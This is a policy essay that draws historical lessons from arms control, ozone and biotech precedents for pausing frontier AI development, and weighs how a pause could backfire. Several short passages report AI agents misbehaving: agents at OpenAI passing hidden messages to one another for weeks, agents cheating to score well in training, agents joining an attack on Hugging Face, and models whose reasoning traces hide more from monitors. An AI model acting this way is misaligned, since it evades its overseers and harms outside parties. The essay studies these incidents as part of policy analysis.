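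Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs within three months and settle the controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

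Stalin had ordered a crash programme a year before the vote, so better drafting probably wouldn't have won him over. The plan would have stopped the Soviets from learning how to build a bomb when the Americans already knew. The race models predict this difficulty, since a country that is behind has less reason to stop than the one in front. China's government could easily see a freeze the same way if the United States proposed one while American labs were ahead.

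The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed for it together because neither wanted more nuclear rivals. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they weren't diverting material from civilian plants to weapons. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament.

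President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. For two decades inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, part of it on a site they had been visiting regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples, but the rules apply only in countries that accept them.

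The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so many states decided against nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Sweden gave up its programme before the treaty took effect. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. The treaty is a good precedent for keeping a technology from spreading but a poor one for restraining the countries that lead in it, since the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

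### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought that such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones, while poorer enemies might find them attractive. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

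The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation whose cover was civilian drug research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued about that explanation for more than a decade. The United States had suspicions from the start, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

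This is the most worrying precedent for limits on AI research. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to expose secret AI research, but the Soviet Union kept a programme with tens of thousands of employees deniable for well over ten years. Former insiders have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Carlsmith fears that this kind of suspicion would keep secret work on algorithms going.

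Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and drug companies. A vaccine plant can also make biological weapons, so an inspector has to learn a great deal about the plant to tell which it is making. Reviewing a rival's AI model for safety would pose a similar problem.

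### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the planet from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. It then worked with Canada, the Nordic countries and the UN's environment programme to press for an international limit, which European producers resisted. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

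The Montreal Protocol originally required countries only to halve CFC production, over about ten years. Scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Once they had, governments tightened the limits several times, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every UN member state eventually joined. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and the UN's scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

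Substitutes explain a lot of this success. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacements, and CFCs were only a small part of its business anyway. But the substitutes weren't simply waiting on a shelf. DuPont had largely given up looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 when it seemed likely again. So the prospect of a limit helped to create the thing that made the limit affordable. (Many of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.)

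Cheating could also be detected without relying on governments' own production figures, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2013. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell back within about a year. Detection took about five years even though the treaty was popular and the violation was measurable, and a secret AI training run would leave no such evidence in the atmosphere.

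### A scientists' pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Although nobody had been hurt and no one inspected laboratories, researchers complied as far as anyone knows.

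The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

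The pause lasted about seven months and ended with a standard for resuming the work, which many proposals for AI lack. It was also easy to maintain because few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists mostly knew one another, and a researcher who ignored the letter risked losing grants and reputation. Genentech, which commercialized the technique, wasn't founded until 1976, and its human insulin came to market in 1982. The 2023 letter asked for an AI pause of similar length, but from companies that already had paying customers.

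The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to exploit the new genetics. The norm worked well among scientists who published their results, but it did not restrain unpublished research in a state laboratory.

### Nuclear power and the price of caution

Restraint has downsides of its own, and nuclear power is the best-studied example. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from the research group where Grace works, shows how differently countries treated the technology. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italy had closed all of its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In the United States, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s and later built national organisations. They never won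 a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Compliance was never in doubt because power stations are too visible to hide. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

AI Impacts estimates what the United States lost as a result by supposing that reactors replaced other plants for another 20% of its electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If they replaced coal, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour from accidents and air pollution, they would save about 20,000 lives and $16 billion in direct costs a year. If they replaced gas, they would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money. The coal figure may be too high for America. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that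 replacing all 104 American reactors, which supplied roughly 20% of the country's electricity, with coal plants in 2005 would have caused "thousands" of extra deaths a year. Coal has also lost more than half its share of American electricity since 2010, mostly to gas, so the gas estimate is now more relevant.

Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes the number in its headline from this working paper. The later journal version,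 *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower range of €3 to €8 billion, but still concludes that the closures would make sense only if officials had enormously overestimated the danger of an accident.

Totals for the whole phase-out differ more. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, claims 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they seem to agree on how deadly the pollution is but disagree about how much extra coal Germany burned. WePlanet assumes that fossil fuels, 98% of them coal, replaced almost all the lost electricity. That is hard to reconcile with the imports that Jarvis and colleagues found, so the lower total is more believable.

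The largest estimate is the least reliable. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) attribute a worldwide fall in the growth of nuclear power, especially in democracies, to Chernobyl. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they calculate that the disaster prevented 389 plants and cost democratic countries 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. Their method extends the trend in new plants from before the 1986 accident. But apart from two recent reactors in Georgia, every reactor that America has completed was under construction by 1978, and Germany began no new ones after 1982. Chernobyl may have prevented a revival, but it can't have caused a halt that began in America eight years earlier.

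Noahpinion doubts that the world lost much by restraining nuclear power, because nuclear never became much cheaper while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. AI Impacts had already argued that nuclear costs were falling in the usual way until about 1970, and that engineers stopped learning how to build reactors cheaply because they stopped building them. South Korea kept building and avoided the rise in costs. Neither argument has much bearing on Germany's closures, which almost certainly caused deaths. Germany had already paid for the plants, and AI Impacts cites an estimate that keeping an existing American reactor running costs $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with at least $129 for a new one.

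The causes of the excess could also affect AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong, get hardly any credit when it goes well, and aren't held to account for refusing something good. An AI regulator would have the same incentives. The public also treated Chernobyl as strong evidence against reactors in general, when it was mainly evidence against a badly designed one. An AI disaster could likewise lead to strict rules for the wrong systems.

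### How common restraint is

Grace thinks that people badly underestimate how often societies hold back from pursuing technologies. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have slowed, including genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, she writes, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have left human cloning alone without a treaty among them. She also argues that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than it looks, even where nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

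AI Impacts has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and schemes to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the companion study on cooling, estimates benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Countries haven't tried it because nobody knows whether it is safe. Scientists and campaigners have opposed even small experiments, which is partly why its safety remains unknown.

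These estimates are rough. For the vaccine trials that might have sped up protection against covid, AI Impacts in one place puts the loss at "many thousands of lives", while its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts it at between 100,000 and a million. The bigger problem is that a benefit to the world doesn't in itself tempt any particular person or company. Nobody would earn a trillion dollars by cooling the planet, and it isn't clear that Pfizer would have made much more money from an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts calls this the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

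The way researchers find such cases also limits what the cases can show. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picking a promising one. This method can prove that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has searched in the same way for technologies that people tried and failed to restrain. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates but says that many need much more analysis.

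Counts of restrained technologies can be biased in both directions. Maas argues that any count is probably too low, because people remember the weapons that states built, while few have heard of ones they didn't, such as Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But some of his entries look like technologies that weren't good enough. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, though poor batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. His list also includes the American defence research agency's decision in the early 1990s to drop a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in favour of more practical computing. If the agency did so because the results were disappointing, its decision is little evidence of what governments will do once such machines work.

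### What carries over to AI

| Technology | Private profit at stake | Ease of copying | What outsiders could check | Who had to hold back | Harm before restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Little | Hard, because the material is scarce | Reactors, enrichment plants, material | States | Two destroyed cities |
| Biological weapons | Little | Easy with a strain and the skills | Very little | States | Some wartime use |
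| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes | Easy chemistry, but needs factories | Production, and the gas itself | A few dozen large producers | An ozone hole |
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none yet | Easy for specialists | Almost nothing | A small group of laboratories | None |
| Nuclear power | Large, but hard to capture | Hard | Every power station | National governments | Accidents, mostly with few deaths |
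| Frontier AI | Very large | Easy for weights and methods, hard for chips | Chips and data centres, but not ideas | A handful of companies, mainly in two countries | Break-ins and other limited incidents |

The clearest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is commercial value. Anthrax was not a lucrative product, and DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. Investors in AI companies are paying for better models, which have no full substitute, though narrower AI tools might be a partial one. AI companies also have products to sell at every stage of development. The Verfassungsblog essay adds that states have found it easiest to drop technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way.

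The slow pace of agreement is almost as serious a problem. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and 24 between Baruch's speech and the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. If the computing power needed for a given AI performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of more than 700,000 in thirteen years. That rate is unlikely to hold for so long, but a limit negotiated at the pace of those treaties would still be obsolete before it took effect. Asilomar shows that a pause can happen within months when researchers agree among themselves.

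The small number of actors seems to make AI easier to restrain than people often suppose. Far fewer companies can build a frontier model today than there were states that considered building a nuclear weapon, and the supply of chips depends on a few indispensable firms. This advantage fades as methods improve and as weights spread, since weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied at no cost.

People didn't always wait for visible harm before restraining a technology. Berg's group acted on a hypothesis, and the ozone negotiators responded to the ozone hole while its cause was still in dispute. But memorable accidents have done more to move the public. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. The attack on Hugging Face was a similar warning about AI, but it caused no deaths that would make it memorable.

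Restraint of AI might also need to succeed more often than past restraint did. AI Impacts notes that most earlier risks grew with the amount of the technology, so two power stations produced about twice the waste of one. A restraint that stopped nine plants out of ten therefore removed most of the danger. If a single superintelligent system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping nine projects out of ten would mainly delay the danger. An AI treaty might therefore fail with as many exceptions as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts as a success even though four nuclear-armed countries are outside it.

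The record partly supports both the optimists and the pessimists. Grace is right that restraint is common, and that there are many counterexamples to the claim that a valuable technology can't be stopped. But the pessimists are right that no past case combines AI's private profits, ease of copying and speed. Carlsmith replies that extreme danger can produce extreme effort, and borrows the example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. But those countries were fighting an enemy they could see and building weapons as fast as they could, so their effort is a better precedent for a race than for a pause.

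AI may most closely resemble a mixture of two past cases. Chips are like nuclear material, which inspectors have monitored with partial success for decades, because both are scarce, bulky and hard to make. Algorithms are like biological weapons research, which a government can hide in a few buildings and deny. If these comparisons hold, countries could probably slow the spread of the largest training runs, but at least one of them would probably continue research in secret, and the others would take years to prove it.

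## Ways restraint could increase risk

Restraint can slow AI as intended and still increase the danger to the world. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), a reply to that year's open letter, is an early and wide-ranging statement of this view. Most of its objections are to the clumsy, partial pause that Belrose expects governments to adopt, and a better-designed pause could avoid many of them. But Belrose also argues that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions enforcing it could become a permanent tyranny.

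Belrose puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A commenter on Belrose's essay replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a good reason to consider a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would lower the risk.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* opposes almost every kind of restraint. It argues that supporters have never explained why going slower would lead to more care or better decisions, except for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for more intelligent humans. The pauses of 2026 suggest an answer, because OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment during its pause and Anthropic used its delay to fix thousands of vulnerabilities. But the companies chose to use the time that way, and a slowdown caused by, say, a chip shortage might produce no extra care.

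### Chips and methods pile up

Governments could forbid large training runs for two years but let factories go on making chips. If the computing power available for a single run grew fivefold a year during that time, a developer could end the pause with a run 25 times (5 × 5) as large as the last one. Writers on AI call this unused computing power an overhang.

Better methods can accumulate too. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, two years of research would let each chip do the work of eight. The effective jump could then be 25 × 8 = 200-fold. The table shows how this changes if governments also limit chips or if investors lose interest. The growth rates in the middle two rows are invented.

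| What happens to chips during the two years | Yearly growth in computing power | Possible jump from chips alone | Possible jump if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production continues as before | 5 times | 25 times | 200 times |
| Investment falls | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| Governments cap production | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 18 times |
| Nobody adds chips | None | None | 8 times |

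Most of the 25-fold jump comes from buying more chips and using them for longer, rather than from better chip design. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum would buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Over two years, the same trend gives only a 1.7-fold increase. A pause would probably discourage investors who were paying for better models, but companies would still buy chips to serve customers with the models they already have.

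Without the pause, developers would have had the same 25-fold increase by the same date. So an overhang can cancel the delay, but in this example it doesn't make a dangerous model arrive any earlier. The harm comes from skipping the models in between. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden leaps, because researchers learn by finding faults in each model and can use well-tested models to help oversee slightly stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate over a pause, describes the worry as sudden progress replacing gradual progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that society would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

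The size of the leap after a pause is much less certain. Belrose argues that each further increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement, which is one reason to expect gradual progress without a pause. These diminishing returns also make a 25-fold jump less alarming. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3, so a 25-fold jump would be somewhat smaller than that step. Developers would also need time to get such a large run working. They could still train models of intermediate sizes first, though competitors who had all been waiting two years would be in a hurry.

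Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the limit gradually. If chip capacity continues to grow fivefold a year after the pause and the largest permitted training run grows at the same rate, developers stay two years behind the old trend and never make a leap. If the largest permitted run grows tenfold a year instead, they catch up in about 4.6 years. Belrose accepts that a gradual end would help but doubts that governments would manage one, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up.

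Belrose also criticised the 2023 proposals for not restricting hardware research. That criticism applies to OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, which would let better chips and methods accumulate until the limit rose, but not to the draft treaty or the hardwired pause, which both limit chips. Short waits create little overhang. Even if all training stopped for 60 days, the shorter of Amodei's waiting periods, computing power growing fivefold a year would rise by only about 30%.

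Researchers have measured both the growth of computing power and the improvement in methods. But nobody has yet observed a sudden jump in AI after a pause, so the claim that an overhang would make AI more dangerous is based on reasoning.

### The careful fall behind

*Pause For Thought* observes that if America pauses and China doesn't, America ends up where it started except that China has caught up. Less cautious companies can catch up in the same way, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose expects other governments to take advantage of a pause by courting investment, and the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without one. Many of them could work remotely instead of moving.

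A pause by a careful developer can increase the overall risk if it gives a careless rival time to catch up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the careful developer has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. The rival has the other 30% chance, with a 25% risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 25% = 18%. If pausing cuts the careful developer's own risk to 12%, the pause lowers the overall risk only if that developer still has a better than about 54% chance of finishing first.

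The harm is greater if the rival would use its victory to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith worries that restraint could let an authoritarian country gain permanent military and economic dominance. If the rival winning without a catastrophe would be a third as bad as a catastrophe, the careful developer in the example needs to keep about a 64% chance of finishing first.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI safety are often too quick to dismiss this trade-off. Some assume that nobody could control a superintelligence, and others that permanent authoritarian rule couldn't be remotely as bad as extinction. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that the trade-off is unnecessary because a country can turn away from highly capable general AI without compromising its security, "quite the opposite". He would be right if such systems were uncontrollable, since winning the race would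 then give nobody any power. But if some government could control one, its rivals would have a serious problem that tool AI might not solve.

It is also unclear whether China would be the more careless developer. China already makes companies register and test their models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American laboratory. However, a comment under *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* quotes a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that warns of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". The report partly blames the Communist Party's efforts to speed up AI development, though the commenter admits that its perspective is relatively hawkish. Another comment replies that China, like the West, has a lot to lose from dangerous AI.

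The simplest way for a leader to avoid being overtaken is to pause for less time than its lead (see "Restraint by one company or one country"). A longer pause would need to include its rivals. Carlsmith notes that an agreement could in principle freeze everyone in place, which would preserve the leader's position, though a country that is behind may refuse for that reason. A comment on Belrose's essay says the crux of the debate is whether other countries join.

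A pause could also make war more likely if some countries don't join. Belrose fears that a country with strong public support for its pause would be tempted to attack one that kept going, and quotes Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But racing could lead to war too, a danger Patell and Guest want to reduce.

### Power in too few hands

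Carlsmith worries that restraint could do net harm, mainly by concentrating power. This worry applies only to some forms of restraint. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone. A national regulator gains the power to stop a project but doesn't have to own any AI.

The danger grows when restraint has to cover rival states. Without a neutral body that they all trust to judge one another's models, governments might merge their work into a single international project that shares all its methods. Nobody outside the project would then have comparable AI with which to resist it. Or one country might become strong enough, perhaps with the help of its own AI, to impose limits on everyone else. It would then be asking the world to give up a technology that it kept for itself.

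Even an agreement between equals would need an unusually powerful enforcer, because the commercial and military rewards for cheating would be so large. Bostrom lists a totalitarian future among the possible results, and Belrose considers this risk serious enough to reject a global pause. The likelihood of such a future is hard to estimate. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without becoming a world government, but they have never had to police software research.

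Power might also concentrate if nobody showed restraint. A company whose models did most of its research could get far ahead of its competitors, or a government could take that company over. Carlsmith argues that slower development might help by giving countries time to strengthen the checks and balances that keep any one group from taking control. Governments that weren't convinced that losing control of AI is a real danger might still join an agreement to prevent a rival from suddenly trying to dominate the others.

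Comparing restraint with an unrestrained race requires looking at who would hold power and what could limit them. The winner of a race would face only the limits that already existed, and AI might help it escape those. The founders of a joint project could set limits on its power in advance, but if those limits failed, no competitor would be left to resist. A licensing body that could refuse permission but couldn't build anything looks safer than either. Its officials might still favour some applicants, but they would be much less able to seize control of a country.

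In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that control over frontier AI could drift towards the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" even without a pause, as governments react to real security risks. He proposes dividing this power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. Carlsmith suggests similar protections for an international regime, including several independent bodies, transparency requirements and sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date unless its members renew them.

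Sunset clauses on AI limits make it harder for an enforcement body to become permanent, but everyone then knows when the race may restart. A company or country that expected the limits to lapse in three years would have a reason to stockpile chips. A sunset clause would therefore work better alongside limits on chips and a rule for relaxing the AI limits gradually after the expiry date.

These fears rest mostly on reasoning and general political history. No government has used AI restraint to take power, and no country has yet turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance.

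### Work that goes out of sight

A ban may not stop the work it forbids. Belrose predicts that illegal laboratories would appear in countries that pause, and that they would avoid detection by training their models on hardware rented in other countries. They would probably be less careful than the legal laboratories they replaced, and they couldn't easily ask outsiders for help when something went wrong. Other laboratories would stay within the letter of the law. For example, if a rule defined a frontier model by its size, they could build smaller models that were more capable for their size.

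Bostrom warns that a government might exempt national security work from its pause, which would push AI development from civilian companies into the military. He expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. An exemption could also make a coup easier, because the military would control the strongest models as well as the weapons it already had.

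The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can sign a ban and then expand the forbidden work in secret. There is much less evidence that AI companies would go underground. A frontier training run currently needs a very large number of chips, and anyone who ran one illegally would risk prison. Each advance made by an underground laboratory would probably be more dangerous than the same advance made openly, but the laboratory would make far fewer of them. Secrecy becomes a bigger problem as dangerous AI needs less hardware (see "An international agreement and how it could be checked").

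The comparison should also account for how secret AI development already is. OpenAI's agents left one another messages for weeks before the people responsible understood what was happening, and nobody outside the company knew. Restraint that included evaluators based at AI companies and mandatory incident reports would make such work more visible.

Much therefore depends on which stage of development the rules cover. If a law restricts only the release of dangerous models, a company can comply by using its best model only for internal research, where customers and independent testers can't see what it does. Rules on training and internal use would remove that incentive. Applying them to military projects as well would close Bostrom's loophole, though governments will be reluctant to let inspectors into those projects. An amnesty for people who declare chips or past work might also reveal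 some hidden activity.

### Safety researchers without new models

Belrose argues that alignment research depends on trying methods on real models, seeing how they fail and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. Because so many alignment methods also make models more useful, alignment research might be impossible to advance without also advancing capabilities.

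As evidence, Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and much of their work was philosophy, theory or toy experiments. Belrose says that MIRI, then at the forefront of the field, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and that a well-known research programme started by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2016 proved mostly irrelevant to modern systems. Later researchers, who had language models to study, showed that training from human feedback could turn hard-to-control models into helpful assistants, and that models could write useful criticism of AI answers.

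This history is useful but imperfect evidence about a pause, because the early field was also small and had to guess what kind of AI would eventually matter. During a pause today, researchers would know much more about that and would still have every model built so far. Experience since 2023 supports Belrose on one important point, because the agents that helped correct ten alignment failures at Anthropic depended on models much stronger than GPT-4.

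Another part of Belrose's argument has held up less well. Belrose expected training to remove most hidden bad intentions, since developers can read and change every number inside a model, and a secret plan to harm people wouldn't help it score well. But developers can read every number and still not know what the model has learned. Readers objected in the comments that a model might behave well in training and differently elsewhere, and that nobody could reliably tell such a model from a safe one. In OpenAI's case, some agents did score well by looking for ways to cheat, and training rewarded them for it.

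Researchers still have plenty to study without building stronger models. Nobody has fully explained why so many of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they recognised as unethical, or how to monitor a model whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to. In 2023 Belrose could argue that researchers would soon run out of useful work on existing models, but in late 2026 they probably have enough to last through a one-year pause. A ten-year pause is different, because the failures of much more capable systems might not appear in today's models at all.

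A pause could also restrict work on existing models. Belrose expects governments to demand approval for safety research that might increase capabilities, and compares the likely delays with those the FDA causes in medicine. Carlsmith wants any restraint to explicitly provide for alignment research, including access to sufficiently capable models and enough computing power to run many AI researchers. Governments could reserve part of each monitored data centre for this work, but they would need someone other than the companies to decide what qualified.

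### Too early, too late or too unpopular

There might be political support for only one pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another one later, when, in his models, it would do the most good.

Suppose the public will accept only a single one-year pause, which would cut the risk from AI by half a percentage point now or by three points later. Waiting is better if the chance of still being able to pause at the right moment is more than one in six. That threshold is low, which favors waiting, but the chance depends on preparation and could easily be below one in six if governments have no inspectors, legal powers or agreed trigger when the moment comes. Small early restraints might also serve as good practice and so make a later pause more likely.

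Even calling for a pause has risks. Bostrom says that if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. The 2023 letter is a partial test of this. No laboratory carried out the proposed six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the leading laboratories were endorsing a slower pace. The letter may have hurt its signatories' reputations in the meantime, but it did not prevent later calls for restraint.

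Backlash could take other forms. AI companies might unite against their critics, play down the dangers and cut the influence and funding of safety researchers. Attitudes to AI could become so polarised that legislators could no longer pass detailed rules, and a few campaigners might turn to violence. Bostrom also worries about a recession, which would be a real possibility if an industry with so much money invested in it suddenly stopped. He thinks people with less hope for the future would fight harder over what was left. But he notes that failed calls for a pause might increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

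Political support can also go into rules that achieve nothing. Bostrom describes "safety theater", in which companies put their effort into paperwork while the real dangers remain. In a discussion under Belrose's essay, a commenter defended a pause as a temporary step towards stronger international rules. Belrose replied that supporters of a pause can't assume those rules will follow, and have to ask whether the pause would still be worth having if they didn't. This is a fair demand, and a pause that is useful only as a step towards a treaty should include a way to end it if the treaty never comes.

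A pause could also last too long. When the agreed end date arrives, officials may prefer to wait a little longer, and then do the same again. Bostrom considers this unlikely while several developers are competing, but more plausible under a single international body with wide discretion. Some past moratoriums have ended, while others persist. Scientists lifted the one on recombinant DNA within months. The United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed in 2017, under new rules. Many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. The difference may be how much people wanted the work to resume. If so, a permanent ban on AI looks unlikely unless the public comes to see the technology itself as shameful.

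There is little systematic evidence about these political effects. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes polarisation and bad regulation among the possible harms, and quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, on how easily people overestimate the good they do. Karnofsky puts the odds that such work helps at "worse than 51/49", yet still thinks it worth doing. Campaigners can limit the harm from a mistake by asking for measures that governments can reverse, and by stating in advance what evidence would make them support ending a pause.

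### The risks of different forms

Bostrom compares three ways a pause could happen. In the table below, the entries on power and secrecy mostly follow his reasoning, and the others are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Possible harm | A leader uses up its lead | One country imposes a moratorium | Many countries agree to a prohibition | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
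| A sudden jump afterwards | Small, because the pause is short | Moderate | Large if chips keep accumulating | Measured trends for chips and methods, reasoning for the jump |
| Less careful developers take over | Small if it resumes in time | Large if the pause outlasts the lead | Small if everyone complies | Mostly reasoning |
| Power concentrates | Small | Moderate, and worse with a military exemption | Potentially very large | Reasoning and general political history |
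| Work becomes secret | Small | Moderate | Large if checks are weak | History for states, reasoning for illegal laboratories |
| Researchers lack newer models | Small | Depends on its length and exemptions | Potentially large over many years | The history of alignment research |
| Bad timing or backlash | Small | Moderate to large | Large | A few cases, mostly reasoning |

The least dangerous form of restraint, in which a leader pauses until a competitor catches up, also gains the least time. It needs no new enforcement body and ends on its own.

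A national moratorium can last longer, but Bostrom thinks its risks depend partly on how it comes about. It is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence. Yet a mass movement may be the only way for campaigners to get a moratorium. A law that let companies proceed once they met a safety standard might avoid this problem, though he doubts that legislators could define the standard precisely enough.

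A global prohibition that covered everyone, including armies, would avoid some of the dangers of a national one. But if the enforcers refused to let development restart, it could not continue anywhere else. If American and Chinese projects are level and dangerous systems are close, Bostrom suggests a much smaller measure, in which the two governments suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Neither would have to give up a lead, and the inspectors would need far less power than a permanent world authority. The inspectors could still miss smaller hidden sites, and both governments would have to decide beforehand how quickly training could grow once the period ended.

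## What pressing for restraint has achieved

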